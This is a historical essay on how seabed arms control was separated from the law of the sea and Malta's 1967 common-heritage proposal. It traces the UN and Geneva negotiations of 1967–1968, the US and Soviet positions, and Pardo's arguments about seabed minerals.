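# Separating Seabed Arms Control from the Law of the Sea and the Common Heritage

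## What was at stake on the seabed, and who was negotiating it?

The Seabed Treaty, which opened for signature in February 1971, bans nuclear weapons and other weapons of mass destruction from the ocean floor beyond a twelve-mile coastal zone. The United Nations Convention on the Law of the Sea, which 119 countries signed on 10 December 1982, covers almost everything else, including how far a country's authority extends from its coast, who may fish and drill there, how warships and tankers pass through straits, and on what terms anyone may mine the deep seabed. Both agreements go back to Malta's proposal in August 1967 that the United Nations deal with the seabed beyond national jurisdiction as one subject, weapons and minerals together. By March 1969 governments were negotiating over weapons in Geneva and over resources and jurisdiction in New York, in committees with different members and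 working methods.

Much of the reason for keeping seabed arms control separate lies in the law of the sea, the international rules on what countries may do in each part of the ocean. In the 1960s those rules did not settle how far from shore a country's authority extended. Any agreement about the seabed "beyond national jurisdiction", whether on weapons or minerals, therefore depended on a boundary that had not been defined.

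### The ocean zones after 1958

For most of the nineteenth century the great powers held that a coastal country's sovereignty ended three nautical miles (about 5.6 kilometres) from shore. *The Origins of the 1982 Convention on the Law of the Sea* (Koh, 1987) traces the slow collapse of that rule. Tommy Koh, a Singaporean diplomat, presided over the last stage of the conference that wrote the Convention. A conference at The Hague in 1930 failed to agree on how far sovereignty should extend. In 1945 President Truman claimed for the United States the resources of its continental shelf, the submerged edge of the continent, and Latin American governments then went much further. In 1952 Chile, Ecuador and Peru jointly declared sovereignty over the sea out to at least 200 miles.

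Eighty-six states met in Geneva in 1958 to put the rules in writing. The International Law Commission's *Law of the sea* lists the four conventions they produced, which cover the territorial sea and contiguous zone, the high seas, fishing, and the continental shelf. Together the conventions divided the ocean into zones but left two of the boundaries unsettled.

The territorial sea is the belt of water closest to land. The UK Foreign Office's *Convention on the Territorial Sea and the Contiguous Zone* (1965) gives the coastal state sovereignty over it, but foreign ships keep a right of "innocent passage", meaning passage that does not threaten the state's peace, order or security. The convention does not set the belt's width. Delegates' proposals in 1958 ranged from three miles to 200, and none won the necessary two-thirds majority. At a second conference in 1960, a Canadian and American plan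 for six miles of territorial sea plus six of exclusive fishing fell one vote short, with 54 votes to 28 and 5 abstentions. The head of the American delegation blamed Chile, Ecuador and Japan, which had withdrawn their support at the last minute.

In a contiguous zone outside its territorial sea, a state could act against ships that broke its customs, tax, immigration or health laws. The delegates did agree to limit this zone to twelve miles from the baseline used for the territorial sea (ordinarily the low-water line). A country that already claimed a twelve-mile territorial sea therefore had no room for a contiguous zone.

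Only the coastal state could exploit its continental shelf. The *1958 Convention on the Continental Shelf* (Centre for International Law, 1958) defines the shelf as the adjacent seabed outside the territorial sea, down to a depth of 200 metres or, past that, "to where the depth of the superjacent waters admits of the exploitation" of its resources. Because of that last phrase, each advance in drilling moved the boundary outward. Read literally, the definition could eventually let the shelves of opposite continents meet in mid-ocean. The word "adjacent" weighed against that reading, but nobody could say how far from the coast it reached. An early commentary, *Geneva Convention on the Continental Shelf*, found the convention's main shortcomings in the article containing this definition and the one after it.

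Everything seaward of the territorial sea was high seas, open to all, including the water and air above the continental shelf. Fifty miles out, a coastal state might have the sole right to the oil below while a foreign fleet held exercises freely on the water above. The conventions set up no particular regime for the deep seabed beyond the shelf. In *Marine Mineral Resources*, a paper given in mid-1968, Frosch, the US Navy's assistant secretary for research, described the working rule as a law of capture, under which title to minerals came only with dredging them up.

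Few of the newer states felt bound by the older law of the sea, which they had played no part in writing. The number of independent states had doubled in the decade before Malta's proposal, according to the UN Audiovisual Library of International Law (2008), and most of the new states had not joined the 1958 conventions. Fish and minerals mattered to them at least as much as the passage of fleets.

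### Straits, minerals and military hardware

By the late 1960s, states were moving towards a twelve-mile territorial sea. When the law of the sea conference opened in 1973, 66 states claimed twelve miles, 25 kept to three, 15 claimed between four and ten, and eight claimed 200 (United Nations, 1998).

Widening the territorial sea from three miles to twelve alarmed the naval powers because of its effect on straits. Once the countries on both shores claim twelve miles, a strait less than twenty-four miles wide has no high seas left in it. According to the UN survey, more than a hundred international straits would lose their high seas in this way, including Gibraltar (8 miles wide), Bab el Mandeb (14), Malacca (20) and Hormuz (21). Innocent passage was a poor substitute for the freedom of the high seas, because submarines must surface and show their flag, and aircraft have no right of innocent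 passage.

On this point the United States and the Soviet Union had the same interest. Moscow had claimed a twelve-mile territorial sea since 1927, when it had a small navy and wanted to keep foreign ships at a distance. Koh writes that in 1967 it suggested to Washington and others that the twelve-mile limit be accepted everywhere, provided that a corridor of high seas remained through international straits. According to *Oceans Policy*, a State Department guide to declassified papers, American and Soviet negotiators had two draft articles by July 1968 and were working on a third, about fishing rights, that December.

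Washington declined to recognise any claim beyond three miles, but it was not firmly attached to that limit. According to the U.S. Naval Institute's *Three Mile Limit* (1967), the American government told the Netherlands in 1896 that it would not object to six miles if enough maritime powers agreed. In 1969, *Memorandum From Robert Osgood of the National Security Council Staff* called the three-mile position "our bargaining lever" for a satisfactory agreement on straits.

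Industry was moving into deeper water. According to the UN survey, offshore oil production rose from less than a million tons in 1954 to close to 400 million by the late 1960s. Companies were also becoming interested in the metals in potato-shaped nodules on the ocean floor, some five kilometres down, though commercial mining had not yet begun.

The military possibilities were less clear. The UN survey mentions designs for anti-ballistic-missile systems on the seabed. Frosch thought that several nations could already use the ocean floor for military purposes, and that new diving techniques, submersibles and sensors might allow greater use. At least one use was more than speculative. *Seabed Arms Control Treaty*, a history from the Federation of American Scientists, reports that the United States regarded submarine surveillance systems fixed to the ocean floor as essential to its defence.

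The oil industry and the Pentagon disagreed about how far the continental shelf should extend. The National Petroleum Council, an industry body that advised the Interior Department, began a study in January 1968 that became *Petroleum Resources Under the Ocean Floor* (1968). According to a State Department paper attached to *Memorandum From F. Allen Harris, Special Assistant to the Legal Adviser*, the council held that the United States already had exclusive rights down to where the continental mass meets the abyssal floor. The Defense Department wanted the shelf to stop at a depth of 200 metres. The State Department's compromise, in the second half of 1969, kept full resource rights to 200 metres and added an "intermediate zone" beyond. In that zone, the coastal state would license mining and pay a small royalty for international development, but would have no say over other countries' military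 activities.

The Pentagon's reasoning explains much of the later American conduct. In *Letter From the Deputy Secretary of Defense (Nitze)*, sent to Secretary of State Dean Rusk around the start of 1969, Nitze wrote that a wider continental shelf would put American seabed activities under the control of coastal states. He expected that control to spread over time from the seabed to the water above it. He reasoned that zones created for a limited purpose had not stayed limited, and that other governments would tend to treat the first agreed boundary as a boundary of full sovereignty. He therefore wanted the territorial sea and straits settled before the shelf, or at least alongside it.

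Arms control further complicated the question of where the shelf should end. A ban on all military activity beyond the shelf would have made its edge a military frontier, and Nitze warned that the Pentagon would then have to reconsider where it wanted the edge to be. The Pentagon saw no undue danger in Geneva talks about weapons of mass destruction alone. Some months earlier, Frosch had said that mineral resources and arms control "do not necessarily travel hand-in-hand", even if proposals for new seabed regimes often linked them. Both men worked for a department with an obvious interest in keeping its installations out of a general settlement. Their papers are therefore good evidence of what the American military wanted, but weaker evidence that the two subjects were separable.

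### The negotiating bodies

Malta took its proposal to the First Committee of the UN General Assembly, which handles political and security questions and gives every UN member one vote. The committee decides by simple majority and passes its drafts to the full Assembly, where important questions need two-thirds of the members present and voting. Sponsors of seabed resolutions usually sought much broader support than these rules required. The United Nations record of the 1967 debate lists forty-three co-sponsors for the first resolution. The following year the Assembly voted 112 to none, with seven abstentions, to adopt *Examination of the question of the reservation exclusively for peaceful purposes* (1968), which made the Seabed Committee permanent. These majorities carried political weight, but an Assembly resolution could not by itself oblige a state to give up a weapon or a claim.

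The Seabed Committee did the detailed work on resources and jurisdiction. It started in December 1967 as an ad hoc body of 35 states. The UN General Assembly's *Resolution 2340 (XXII)* (1967) lists Chile, Ecuador and El Salvador among them, which had all made 200-mile claims of some kind. The permanent committee had 42 members, and the United Nations report on its first year lists equitable geographical distribution among the principles for allocating seats. So many governments wanted to join that the Assembly expanded the committee to 86 members in 1970 and later to 91.

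The committee's officers came largely from small and developing countries. The United Nations' *Summary Records of the Seventh to Eleventh Meetings* (1969) show Amerasinghe of Ceylon (now Sri Lanka) as chairman and Gauci of Malta as rapporteur, the officer responsible for the committee's reports. Galindo Pohl of El Salvador chaired the legal sub-committee. The committee worked by consensus, which meant talking until no member would formally object to a text. This protected minorities, including the superpowers, but it was slow.

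The Geneva disarmament committee was smaller and more hierarchical. The United States and the Soviet Union had agreed on its membership in 1961. It was not part of the UN but reported to the General Assembly. Originally called the Eighteen-Nation Disarmament Committee, it had five members from NATO (the United States, Britain, Canada, Italy, and France, which never took its seat) and five from the Warsaw Pact (the Soviet Union, Bulgaria, Czechoslovakia, Poland, and Romania). The other eight belonged to neither alliance: Brazil, Burma, Ethiopia, India, Mexico, Nigeria, Sweden, and the United Arab Republic (Egypt). Eight more states joined in 1969, and the committee was renamed the Conference of the Committee on Disarmament.

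It too worked by consensus and took no votes on treaty texts, but the American and Soviet representatives were its permanent co-chairmen. They arranged the programme of work together, and when they could agree on a treaty they presented a joint draft for the others to criticise. Other members could and did get changes, but a draft had little chance of becoming a treaty unless the co-chairmen agreed on it.

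Malta, Chile, Ecuador, El Salvador and Peru had no seats in Geneva. Moving a question there from New York excluded the governments with the widest maritime claims from the drafting, although they could still vote on the result when it returned to the General Assembly.

The negotiations also overlapped in time. The United Nations' *Summary Records of the First to Eleventh Meetings* (1969) show that the legal sub-committee met in New York from 12 to 26 March 1969. The Soviet Union presented a draft weapons treaty in Geneva on 18 March. Later that year Melvin Laird, the American defense secretary, complained to Henry Kissinger, the president's national security adviser, that defence needs were not getting enough attention with so many related negotiations running at once. The State Department papers show that Secretary of State William Rogers disagreed and that Kissinger referred the problem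 to a committee of under secretaries.

The dates for weapons in the chronology come from FAS, and those for resources and jurisdiction mainly from Koh and the International Law Commission.

| Year | Weapons | Resources and jurisdiction |
|---|---|---|
| 1967 | August: Malta's proposal | August: Malta's proposal; 18 December: ad hoc Seabed Committee |
| 1968 | | 21 December: permanent Seabed Committee |
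| 1969 | 18 March: Soviet draft; 22 May: US draft; 7 October: joint draft | 15 December: further Assembly resolutions on the seabed |
| 1970 | 7 December: Assembly approves the Seabed Treaty | 17 December: Assembly decides to call a law of the sea conference |
| 1971 | 11 February: treaty opens for signature | |
| 1972 | 18 May: treaty enters into force | |
| 1973 | | December: conference opens |
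| 1977 | 20 June: first review conference opens | |
| 1982 | | 30 April: conference adopts the Convention; 10 December: Convention opens for signature |
| 1983 | September: second review conference | |
| 1989 | September: third review conference | |
| 1994 | | 16 November: Convention enters into force |

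## What did Malta propose in 1967?

On 17 August 1967, Malta's UN mission asked the Secretary-General to put the seabed on the General Assembly's agenda. The UN General Assembly's *Request for the Inclusion of a Supplementary Item in the Agenda* (1967) contains Malta's explanatory memorandum. Malta estimated that the seabed covered about five-sevenths of the world's area. It said the part outside territorial waters and continental shelves was the only area on the planet that states had not yet appropriated, because they had been unable to put it to military or economic use. New technology was making such use possible, and Malta feared that the advanced countries would compete to take over the ocean floor, build fixed military installations on it and use up its resources for their own benefit.

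Malta wanted the seabed declared a common heritage of mankind, and it wanted work to start at once on a treaty with four principles:

- No state may appropriate the seabed beyond the limits of present national jurisdiction "in any manner whatsoever".
- States must explore it in keeping with the principles and purposes of the UN Charter.
- States must use and exploit it with the aim of safeguarding the interests of mankind, and the net financial benefits must go primarily to the development of poor countries.
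- The area is reserved exclusively for peaceful purposes, in perpetuity.

An international agency would take jurisdiction over the area "as a trustee for all countries". It would regulate, supervise and control all activities there and make sure they complied with the treaty. Malta did not specify where present national jurisdiction ended, which military activities the words "peaceful purposes" ruled out, or how the agency would divide the money.

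The interest in peace and the interest in revenue seem to have come from different people. Buttigieg (2016), in *Arvid Pardo*, quotes the recollections of Peter Serracino Inglott, a priest who taught philosophy at the University of Malta. Prime Minister George Borg Olivier had asked Serracino Inglott what a small country could do for peace, and he could think of nothing very concrete until drafts began to arrive from Arvid Pardo, Malta's ambassador to the UN. Serracino Inglott recalled that he was thinking of peace while Pardo was thinking of profits for the neediest nations. Pardo had read John Mero's *The Mineral Resources of the Sea* (1965) and had come to see the seabed as the world's last unclaimed store of wealth.

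### Why Pardo wanted a single agreement

Pardo presented the proposal to the First Committee on 1 November 1967, in a speech of more than three hours. The UN General Assembly's *First Committee, 1515th Meeting* (1967) records his argument for treating weapons and ownership together. He argued that a state with a military base on the ocean floor would have to protect it from spying and harassment, and would almost inevitably proclaim jurisdiction over a large area of the surrounding sea. Sovereignty over a piece of ocean floor could lead to the same result, because a state has authority over the air above its land and might claim similar authority over the water above its seabed. Pardo expected many governments to reject that argument, but he thought their objections would count for little once a state felt a vital need to control who passed near its installations.

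Bases would therefore lead states to claim parts of the seabed, where they could then build more bases. In his letter about a year later, Nitze expressed the same fear that claims would spread, but he wanted to protect American installations, whereas Pardo wanted no installations.

A ban on claims would not by itself have shown what was happening on the seabed. Pardo also wanted "credible assurances" of peaceful use, developed within an international framework, and he explained this more fully in 1969. Elisabeth Mann Borgese, who introduced his collected speeches, *The Common Heritage* (1975), quotes him as telling the General Assembly that the same techniques increasingly served peaceful and military ends. Often only the end product or its use showed the difference. His 1967 speech had given the example of acoustic devices that tracked submarines but could also chart the migration of fish.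 An inspectorate concerned only with weapons would have found such equipment hard to classify, while an agency in charge of all seabed activities would at least have known who had installed it and for what declared purpose.

Revenue was part of the argument because poor coastal countries could seemingly choose instead to support dividing the whole ocean floor among coastal states, then wait until they were able to exploit their portions. Pardo called this an "utter illusion". He did not believe that an advanced country would leave a rich deposit alone merely because it lay under the theoretical jurisdiction of a state that could not mine it. On one reading of the 1958 convention, whoever governed Guam, the Azores or Easter Island would also acquire rights over millions of square miles. Poor countries that exported minerals could also lose from seabed mining, since unrestricted production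 would hold down prices and shrink their markets. Under Malta's plan, an agency would control the mining, and poor countries would give up the prospect of a national share and receive most of the common revenue.

Pardo developed the connection further in 1968. He told the Assembly that disarmament work at the UN would remain "sterile" unless the poorer countries advanced faster. That October he defined the common heritage as a legal principle that implied both an equitable distribution of benefits and peaceful use, because military use might damage the common property.

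The first part of this reasoning is stronger than the last. Pardo could explain step by step how a seabed base would lead to a maritime claim. He did not explain in the same way why a ban on seabed missiles would fail if nobody shared the profits from mining. Instead, he offered a judgement about which bargain poor countries would accept and about the tensions that inequality would cause. There were also precedents for narrower measures. Chile's delegate reminded the committee that the Antarctic Treaty of 1959 had prohibited military measures and frozen territorial claims. The Assembly had passed a resolution against nuclear weapons in orbit in 1963, three years before it approved the wider treaty on outer space. Neither the Antarctic Treaty nor the Outer Space Treaty created an agency with jurisdiction over the area or distributed any revenue.

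### Pardo's claims about weapons and wealth

Pardo told the committee that he would have preferred to avoid the military side, but that governments would be thinking about it whether he mentioned it or not. Missile submarines were then almost impossible to detect, so a country could still strike back from the sea after a nuclear attack. Tracking devices on the ocean floor might make the submarines detectable. Anti-missile systems on undersea mountain ranges might be able to fire more than once at an incoming missile and hit it before its warheads separated. He also imagined nuclear missiles moving about near the bottom, and manned installations whose reactors would make oxygen from seawater. A magazine had reported two weeks earlier that "certain quarters" were considering missiles in capsules off enemy coasts, to be fired by remote control.

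Most of this was conjecture, and Pardo called the developments hypothetical, but he said that the tracking devices were already available. The United States regarded its own seabed surveillance systems as essential, so a strict reading of "exclusively for peaceful purposes" would have prohibited the military use of the ocean floor that it was least willing to give up.

Pardo took his mineral figures largely from Mero, who had calculated the metal content of the nodules on the Pacific floor. The figures were especially striking when compared with reserves on land.

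| Metal | Tons in Pacific nodules | Years of supply at 1960 consumption | Years of supply from known land reserves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manganese | 358 billion | 400,000 | 100 |
| Nickel | 14.7 billion | 150,000 | 100 |
| Copper | 7.9 billion | 6,000 | 40 |
| Cobalt | 5.2 billion | 200,000 | 40 |

Mero's calculation was optimistic, though Pardo described it as conservative. Pardo quoted estimates of total nodule tonnage ranging from 90 billion to 1.7 trillion tons. The manganese in the table weighs about four times as much as all the nodules in the lower estimate, so the table must rest on something near the upper one. Under the lower estimate, the 6,000-year supply of copper would last a little over 300 years. The comparison with land is also uneven, because mining reserves normally include only what a company can extract at a profit, while Mero counted all the metal on the ocean floor.

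The projected profits looked equally good. Mero put the cost of mining, shipping and processing nodules at $28.50 a ton and the value of the recoverable metal at $40 to $100. He calculated that an operation large enough to meet all American demand for nickel would also produce three times the country's annual consumption of manganese and twice its consumption of cobalt. That much output would have depressed the prices on which the profit depended. Pardo recognised the danger to countries that mined these metals on land, but he did not reduce the expected profits to account for lower prices.

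Pardo was also wrong about how soon the seabed would be exploited. He told the committee that commercial exploitation of the ocean floor was "imminent" and that a prototype submersible for mining nodules at depths of up to 4,000 metres was under construction. He repeated an American admiral's prediction that colonies of divers would be living and working 1,500 feet down by 1975. In March 1970 he acknowledged that nobody had yet mined the nodules commercially, and said that once governments had fixed the edge of the continental shelf, the area beyond would probably contain few other minerals worth exploiting.

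That second admission did more damage to the plan. As Mann Borgese explains in her introduction to Pardo, most of the known wealth of the seabed lay on or near the continental shelf, so the common area lost value each time coastal states extended their claims. Pardo had favoured a boundary at a depth of 200 metres or twelve miles from shore, which would have left a good deal of potential oil and gas on the international side. He foresaw the rush to claim jurisdiction, but he overestimated how much would be left for poor countries if his proposal did not stop it.

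### How other governments responded

The American response was divided. In July 1966 President Johnson had called for the deep seas and ocean bottoms to remain "the legacy of all human beings" and had warned against a race to seize them. But many in Congress were suspicious. The House Committee on Foreign Affairs' *United Nations and the Issue of Deep Ocean Resources* (1967) covers five days of hearings, in September and October, on resolutions that opposed giving the UN title to the ocean floor at that time. One congressman asked who had put Malta up to the idea and whether it was acting for the British. Pardo read the questions out at the start of his speech and replied that Malta had taken no advice from any other country.

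In the First Committee, the American delegation proposed a new committee to deal with scientific and legal questions, modeled on the one for outer space. Ambassador Arthur Goldberg set out the policy more fully that December, in a statement recorded in the UN General Assembly's *1639th Plenary Meeting* (1967). He opposed competing claims of sovereignty and wanted the deep ocean floor open to all states without discrimination. Such equal access would most benefit countries with the equipment to use it. He made no commitment to an agency or to revenue for poor countries, and he mentioned arms control only as one of several issues that needed care. The American position therefore differed considerably from Malta's, although both countries used the language of legacy and heritage.

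The Soviet Union also wanted study before commitments. Earlier in 1967 it had asked the Intergovernmental Oceanographic Commission, a scientific body under UNESCO, to set up a working group to draft two conventions, one on seabed mining. The commission limited the group to legal questions about research. In the First Committee, the delegate of Byelorussia, a Soviet republic with its own seat at the UN, argued that it was too early to draw up principles or create a permanent committee. According to the UN General Assembly's *First Committee, 1544th Meeting* (1967), he would have preferred a report from the Secretary-General, though he voted for the resolution.

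Developing countries broadly sympathised with Malta but were more cautious about the details. Ghana went furthest. Its delegate, Akwei, wanted the Assembly to adopt three principles before any committee began work: common heritage, peaceful use, and no national sovereignty over the resources. He also supported an agency with real authority over the ocean floor. Nigeria shared Malta's fear that states would compete to appropriate the seabed and use it for military purposes, but first wanted to co-ordinate the many UN bodies already dealing with the sea.

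Latin American governments had a more immediate concern, that an international regime might begin much closer to shore than the 200 miles that Chile, Ecuador and Peru claimed. In the UN General Assembly's *First Committee, 1526th Meeting* (1967), Chile's delegate, Reyes, explained that Latin American members of the General Committee, which considers what goes on the Assembly's agenda, had discussed their doubts with Pardo and had been satisfied that his proposal would not affect existing jurisdictions.

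Malta also changed the title of the item. It replaced "Declaration and treaty concerning" the reservation of the seabed for peaceful purposes with "Examination of the question of" that reservation, which removed any promise of a treaty. The new title added the subsoil, where the oil and gas were, and replaced "the seas" with "the high seas". Malta and five Latin American states then wrote jointly to the Secretariat to ask that the Spanish version say "present national jurisdictions", in the plural. Reyes insisted that this was more than a matter of grammar, because no single limit was universally accepted and the plural protected each country's own limit.

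The French delegate, Palewski, thought that the reference to present national jurisdiction in the item's title obliged governments to reopen the boundary questions left over from 1958 and 1960. He divided the item into two problems, peaceful use and resources, and warned that the first, which raised "the whole question of arms control", also depended on those boundaries. If he was right, a weapons agreement for the area Malta had described would have to wait until maritime boundaries were settled. Reyes argued that waiting was dangerous because the great powers had no vested interests on the ocean floor yet, and delay would give them time to acquire some.

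### The resolution of December 1967

An open-ended working group, which included both superpowers, Malta and several Latin American states, negotiated a compromise text. India had submitted a paper calling for exclusively peaceful use and an end to national appropriation, but did not insist that the text include these points. The delegate of the Philippines, who had worried about his country's claim to the waters between its islands, described the result as a procedural resolution that committed nobody in advance. On 18 December the Assembly adopted the text as Resolution 2340 by 99 votes to none.

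The resolution kept the two halves of Malta's item together and referred them to the ad hoc Seabed Committee. It left out Malta's treaty principles, the declaration of a common heritage and the agency. It also omitted a moratorium on exploitation, which Pardo had proposed in 1967 but the Assembly took up only in 1969. Paraguay's delegate summarised the committee's task as a study of the "scientific, technical, economic, legal and other aspects" of the question, so weapons, which had come first in Malta's title, fell under "other". Paraguay and Nepal both complained that the committee included no landlocked developing country, although such countries had no coast from which to make their own claims and so depended entirely on a common regime.

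Pardo called the resolution a sound beginning and reminded the Assembly that it still had to formulate principles and negotiate a treaty. Earlier in the same meeting, Goldberg had said he believed members generally agreed that the new committee should work by consensus, as the outer space committee did. Under consensus, either superpower could hold up a principle on weapons or ownership.

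## How was seabed arms control moved to Geneva?

The weapons question moved to the Geneva disarmament committee gradually, without a single deciding vote. The move took about a year, from the ad hoc Seabed Committee's first session in March 1968 to the opening of the Geneva session in March 1969. By December 1968, when the General Assembly decided what the permanent Seabed Committee should do about weapons, the subject was already on the Geneva agenda. The United States and the Soviet Union disagreed about what a seabed treaty should ban, but both wanted to negotiate it in the Geneva committee, which they jointly chaired.

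### The Soviet and American proposals of 1968

The Soviet Union acted first. Its delegate, Malik, raised demilitarisation in the ad hoc committee on 20 March 1968, and his delegation presented a draft resolution on 20 June. The draft, annexed to the UN General Assembly's *Report of the Ad Hoc Committee to Study the Peaceful Uses* (1968), called on all states to use the seabed beyond territorial waters exclusively for peaceful purposes and asked the Geneva committee to urgently consider banning military use of that area.

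The American government had not yet agreed on a position. On 14 May senior officials discussed a narrower proposal from the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency to ban nuclear weapons and other weapons of mass destruction fixed to the seabed. According to the State Department's *Record of Meeting of the Committee of Principals*, the agency's director, William Foster, warned that the UN debates had been considering complete demilitarisation. He thought the best defence against such proposals was a good American one. General Wheeler, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, named several weapon designs that the Pentagon was considering, including tunnels for missiles in capsules and a vehicle that would crawl or sit on the bottom. None was in the Pentagon's five-year programme, but he thought they might become desirable. Secretary of State Rusk asked whether the Soviets knew about SOSUS, the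 American system for detecting submarines from the ocean floor, and an admiral replied that they did. Rusk said that if one side proposed banning weapons of mass destruction and the other complete demilitarisation, the likely result was a standoff.

The officials were working to the UN's timetable because the ad hoc committee would meet again on 17 June, and Rusk wanted the American delegate to have at least something to say. The Pentagon was reluctant to go further than that. On 7 June Nitze sent Foster a memorandum from Defense Secretary Clark Clifford to President Johnson that set out the points still in dispute. Clifford did not accept that a weapons agreement could avoid creating "new and disturbing legal theories and precedents" for the other seabed negotiations. The Joint Chiefs opposed any specific proposal at that time.

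The American draft resolution that followed asked the Geneva committee to define the "factors vital to a workable, verifiable and effective international agreement" against placing weapons of mass destruction on the seabed. This committed the United States to studying a ban without yet proposing one, which was probably about as much as the Pentagon would accept.

In July both governments took the subject directly to Geneva. On 1 July the Soviet Union included the peaceful use of the seabed in a memorandum on urgent measures to stop the arms race, and on 16 July Johnson sent the Geneva committee a message making the same request as the American draft resolution. When the committee recessed at the end of August, its provisional agenda for the next session included the seabed under "Other Collateral Measures". Gerard Smith, who succeeded Foster, later explained in *Memorandum From the Director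 of the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency (Smith)* that the committee used this heading to avoid taking sides, because the Americans regarded the item as a nuclear arms control measure and the Soviets regarded it as a demilitarisation measure.

### "Peaceful purposes" at Rio de Janeiro

The ad hoc committee held its last session in Rio de Janeiro from 19 to 30 August. It spent three meetings on the "other aspects" of the item, mainly the military ones. The UN Secretariat had used only published material for its paper on possible military uses, and some delegations cautioned that important facts might still be unknown.

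There was wide agreement that states should use the seabed beyond national jurisdiction exclusively for peaceful purposes, but much less about what this would forbid.

The strict reading of "peaceful use" excluded any military use. Many delegates wanted to bar all military activity from the area, and one suggestion was that the committee ask the Assembly for an immediate decision to do so. The permissive reading counted a military activity as peaceful if its aims were peaceful and it was consistent with the UN Charter and international law. A state could then patrol, listen and prepare to defend itself on the ocean floor, as long as it did not commit aggression or break a specific agreement.

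Supporters of the permissive reading relied mostly on the connection between the seabed and the water above it. No rule prohibited military activity on the high seas in general, and nobody had proposed one, so they considered it illogical to let a submarine travel freely through the water but forbid it to rest on the bottom. They also argued that countries facing large submarine fleets had a justifiable interest in surveillance devices, and that naval research and military cables should also remain lawful. The comparison with the high seas works well for submarines, which use both the water and the seabed, but it is less convincing for fixed installations, because a right to sail over a place does not obviously include a right to build on it.

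The American delegate adopted the permissive reading on 23 August, in a statement that Smith's paper quotes at length. He supported a General Assembly declaration that the deep ocean floor should be used exclusively for peaceful purposes, but said this phrase did not rule out military activities generally. Limits on particular activities would therefore require a detailed arms control agreement, and he said the Geneva committee should examine whether one was possible for weapons of mass destruction. Whatever such an agreement did not prohibit would continue under the freedom of the seas and, in his words, "exclusively for peaceful purposes", a definition that already covered the SOSUS sensors on the seabed.

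In *Memorandum From the Assistant Secretary of State for International Organization Affairs (Sisco)*, Joseph Sisco told Rusk that the delegation had used wording Rusk had worked out with Clifford. This wording allowed the United States to join all the other members in affirming the principle, while making clear that specific weapons measures should be dealt with in Geneva. Sisco listed this first among the session's accomplishments.

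The phrase "exclusively for peaceful purposes" was useful because governments could accept it without settling what it meant. The Rio session ended with two competing statements of principles. One described the seabed as the common heritage of mankind and envisaged international machinery to distribute the benefits to developing countries. The other left out the common heritage and called for a precise boundary and an agreed regime for exploiting resources. Both reserved the area exclusively for peaceful purposes, but neither defined the phrase.

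The interpretation of "peaceful" also affected the choice of forum. If it meant "non-military", a declaration in New York would have decided the central question about weapons, with the details left for negotiation in Geneva. On the more permissive American reading, the same declaration left every weapon and sensor in place until governments negotiated a separate agreement. This reading was therefore a convenient argument for Geneva, but it cannot fully explain the choice, because the Soviet Union also preferred Geneva even though it wanted to prohibit all military use.

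### Objections to the transfer

Several governments in the ad hoc committee, which the UN General Assembly report does not name, opposed handing the subject over. They argued that Malta's item was "one and indivisible", and that assigning its parts to different bodies would destroy its unity and obstruct effective action. They could point to the 1967 debate. According to the United Nations' *The problem of the prevention of an arms race on the sea-bed*, the Assembly's main concern in that debate had been a single regime for both resources and military use.

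They also questioned whether this was really disarmament. As far as anyone had shown, there were no weapons on the deep seabed to remove, so the task was to keep military activity out of a place it had barely reached. Some called this "non-armament" and thought it belonged with the other rules for the area. Others said that the Geneva committee already had a heavy programme, or that it was only a negotiating body and could take up the seabed only as part of its wider work on general disarmament. Supporters of the move replied that governments had created the committee to end the arms race, and that keeping weapons off the ocean floor was an urgent step towards that goal.

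Few of the objectors wanted to exclude the Geneva committee altogether. One suggestion was that it should identify priorities and general concepts, then advise the new seabed committee, which would take the matter further. Another was that the Assembly should give the Geneva committee a precise mandate while keeping the question on the New York agenda. A third group wanted the ad hoc committee to agree on general principles for the seabed before it considered a referral. There was also a request, important to governments without a seat in Geneva, that all nations be kept informed at every stage, whichever body did the work.

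Tanzania was willing to use the Geneva committee, but it wanted the Assembly to set a broad principle first. It proposed amending both superpowers' draft resolutions so that the Assembly would declare that no state should use the seabed beyond national jurisdiction for any military purpose. The committee would then have considered banning nuclear submarines, fortifications and missile bases from the area. The superpowers would still have negotiated the treaty, but they would have started from a principle that the majority had chosen.

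They had reason to prefer a different starting point. According to George Winthrop Haight's *United Nations Affairs*, 18 of the ad hoc committee's 35 members came from Africa, Asia and Latin America. A declaration against all military use would have been awkward for the United States in particular, which had just said that its military activities on the seabed were peaceful.

### The resolution of December 1968

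The clause that eventually defined the Seabed Committee's role originated in a Belgian proposal at Rio. Belgium suggested a standing committee that would, among other tasks, study the reservation of the seabed for peaceful purposes, taking account of disarmament studies elsewhere. By November the proposal had become part of a First Committee draft resolution with sixty-five co-sponsors, who had added a reference to "international negotiations" on disarmament. This small addition acknowledged that governments might be negotiating about seabed weapons elsewhere while the new committee studied them.

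The Soviet Union objected to the clause for another reason: it covered only the area beyond the limits of national jurisdiction, which on the usual understanding left out the continental shelf. The UN General Assembly's *First Committee, 1605th Meeting* (1968) records the Soviet delegate, Mendelevich, arguing on 11 November that coastal states' rights over their shelves did not extend to military matters. If the ban began only where national jurisdiction ended, he argued, the shelf would remain open to weapons, and it was the part of the seabed where states could actually build installations. Its outer edge was also undefined, so the exempted area could grow. "This is no mere loophole, this wrecks the entire undertaking," he said. He proposed an amendment under which the committee would study peaceful use of everything beyond territorial waters.

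Some delegations had told him that this did not fit the title of the item, an objection he dismissed as a formality. The final text was a compromise that did not require either side to concede where a weapons ban would start. The Assembly took the clause out of the list of the committee's main tasks and gave it a paragraph of its own. That paragraph kept the study "within the context of the title of the item", which preserved the reference to national jurisdiction, but also made it "without prejudice to the limits which may be agreed upon".

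On the same afternoon as the amendment, developing countries were also negotiating among themselves over a proposal to study international machinery for seabed resources. Their spokesmen explained that they moved the study into a separate resolution to avoid upsetting the agreement the sponsors had reached with the socialist countries after long and delicate negotiations. They were also anxious about who would sit on the new committee. Many of them probably cared more about these questions than about exactly how the work on weapons would be divided, although no delegate said so.

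The First Committee left the seabed item unfinished and turned to its disarmament items the next day. The UN General Assembly's *First Committee, 1634th Meeting* (1968) shows that the Soviet memorandum was among them in December. So even in New York, delegates debated the Soviet disarmament proposals separately from the future of the seabed.

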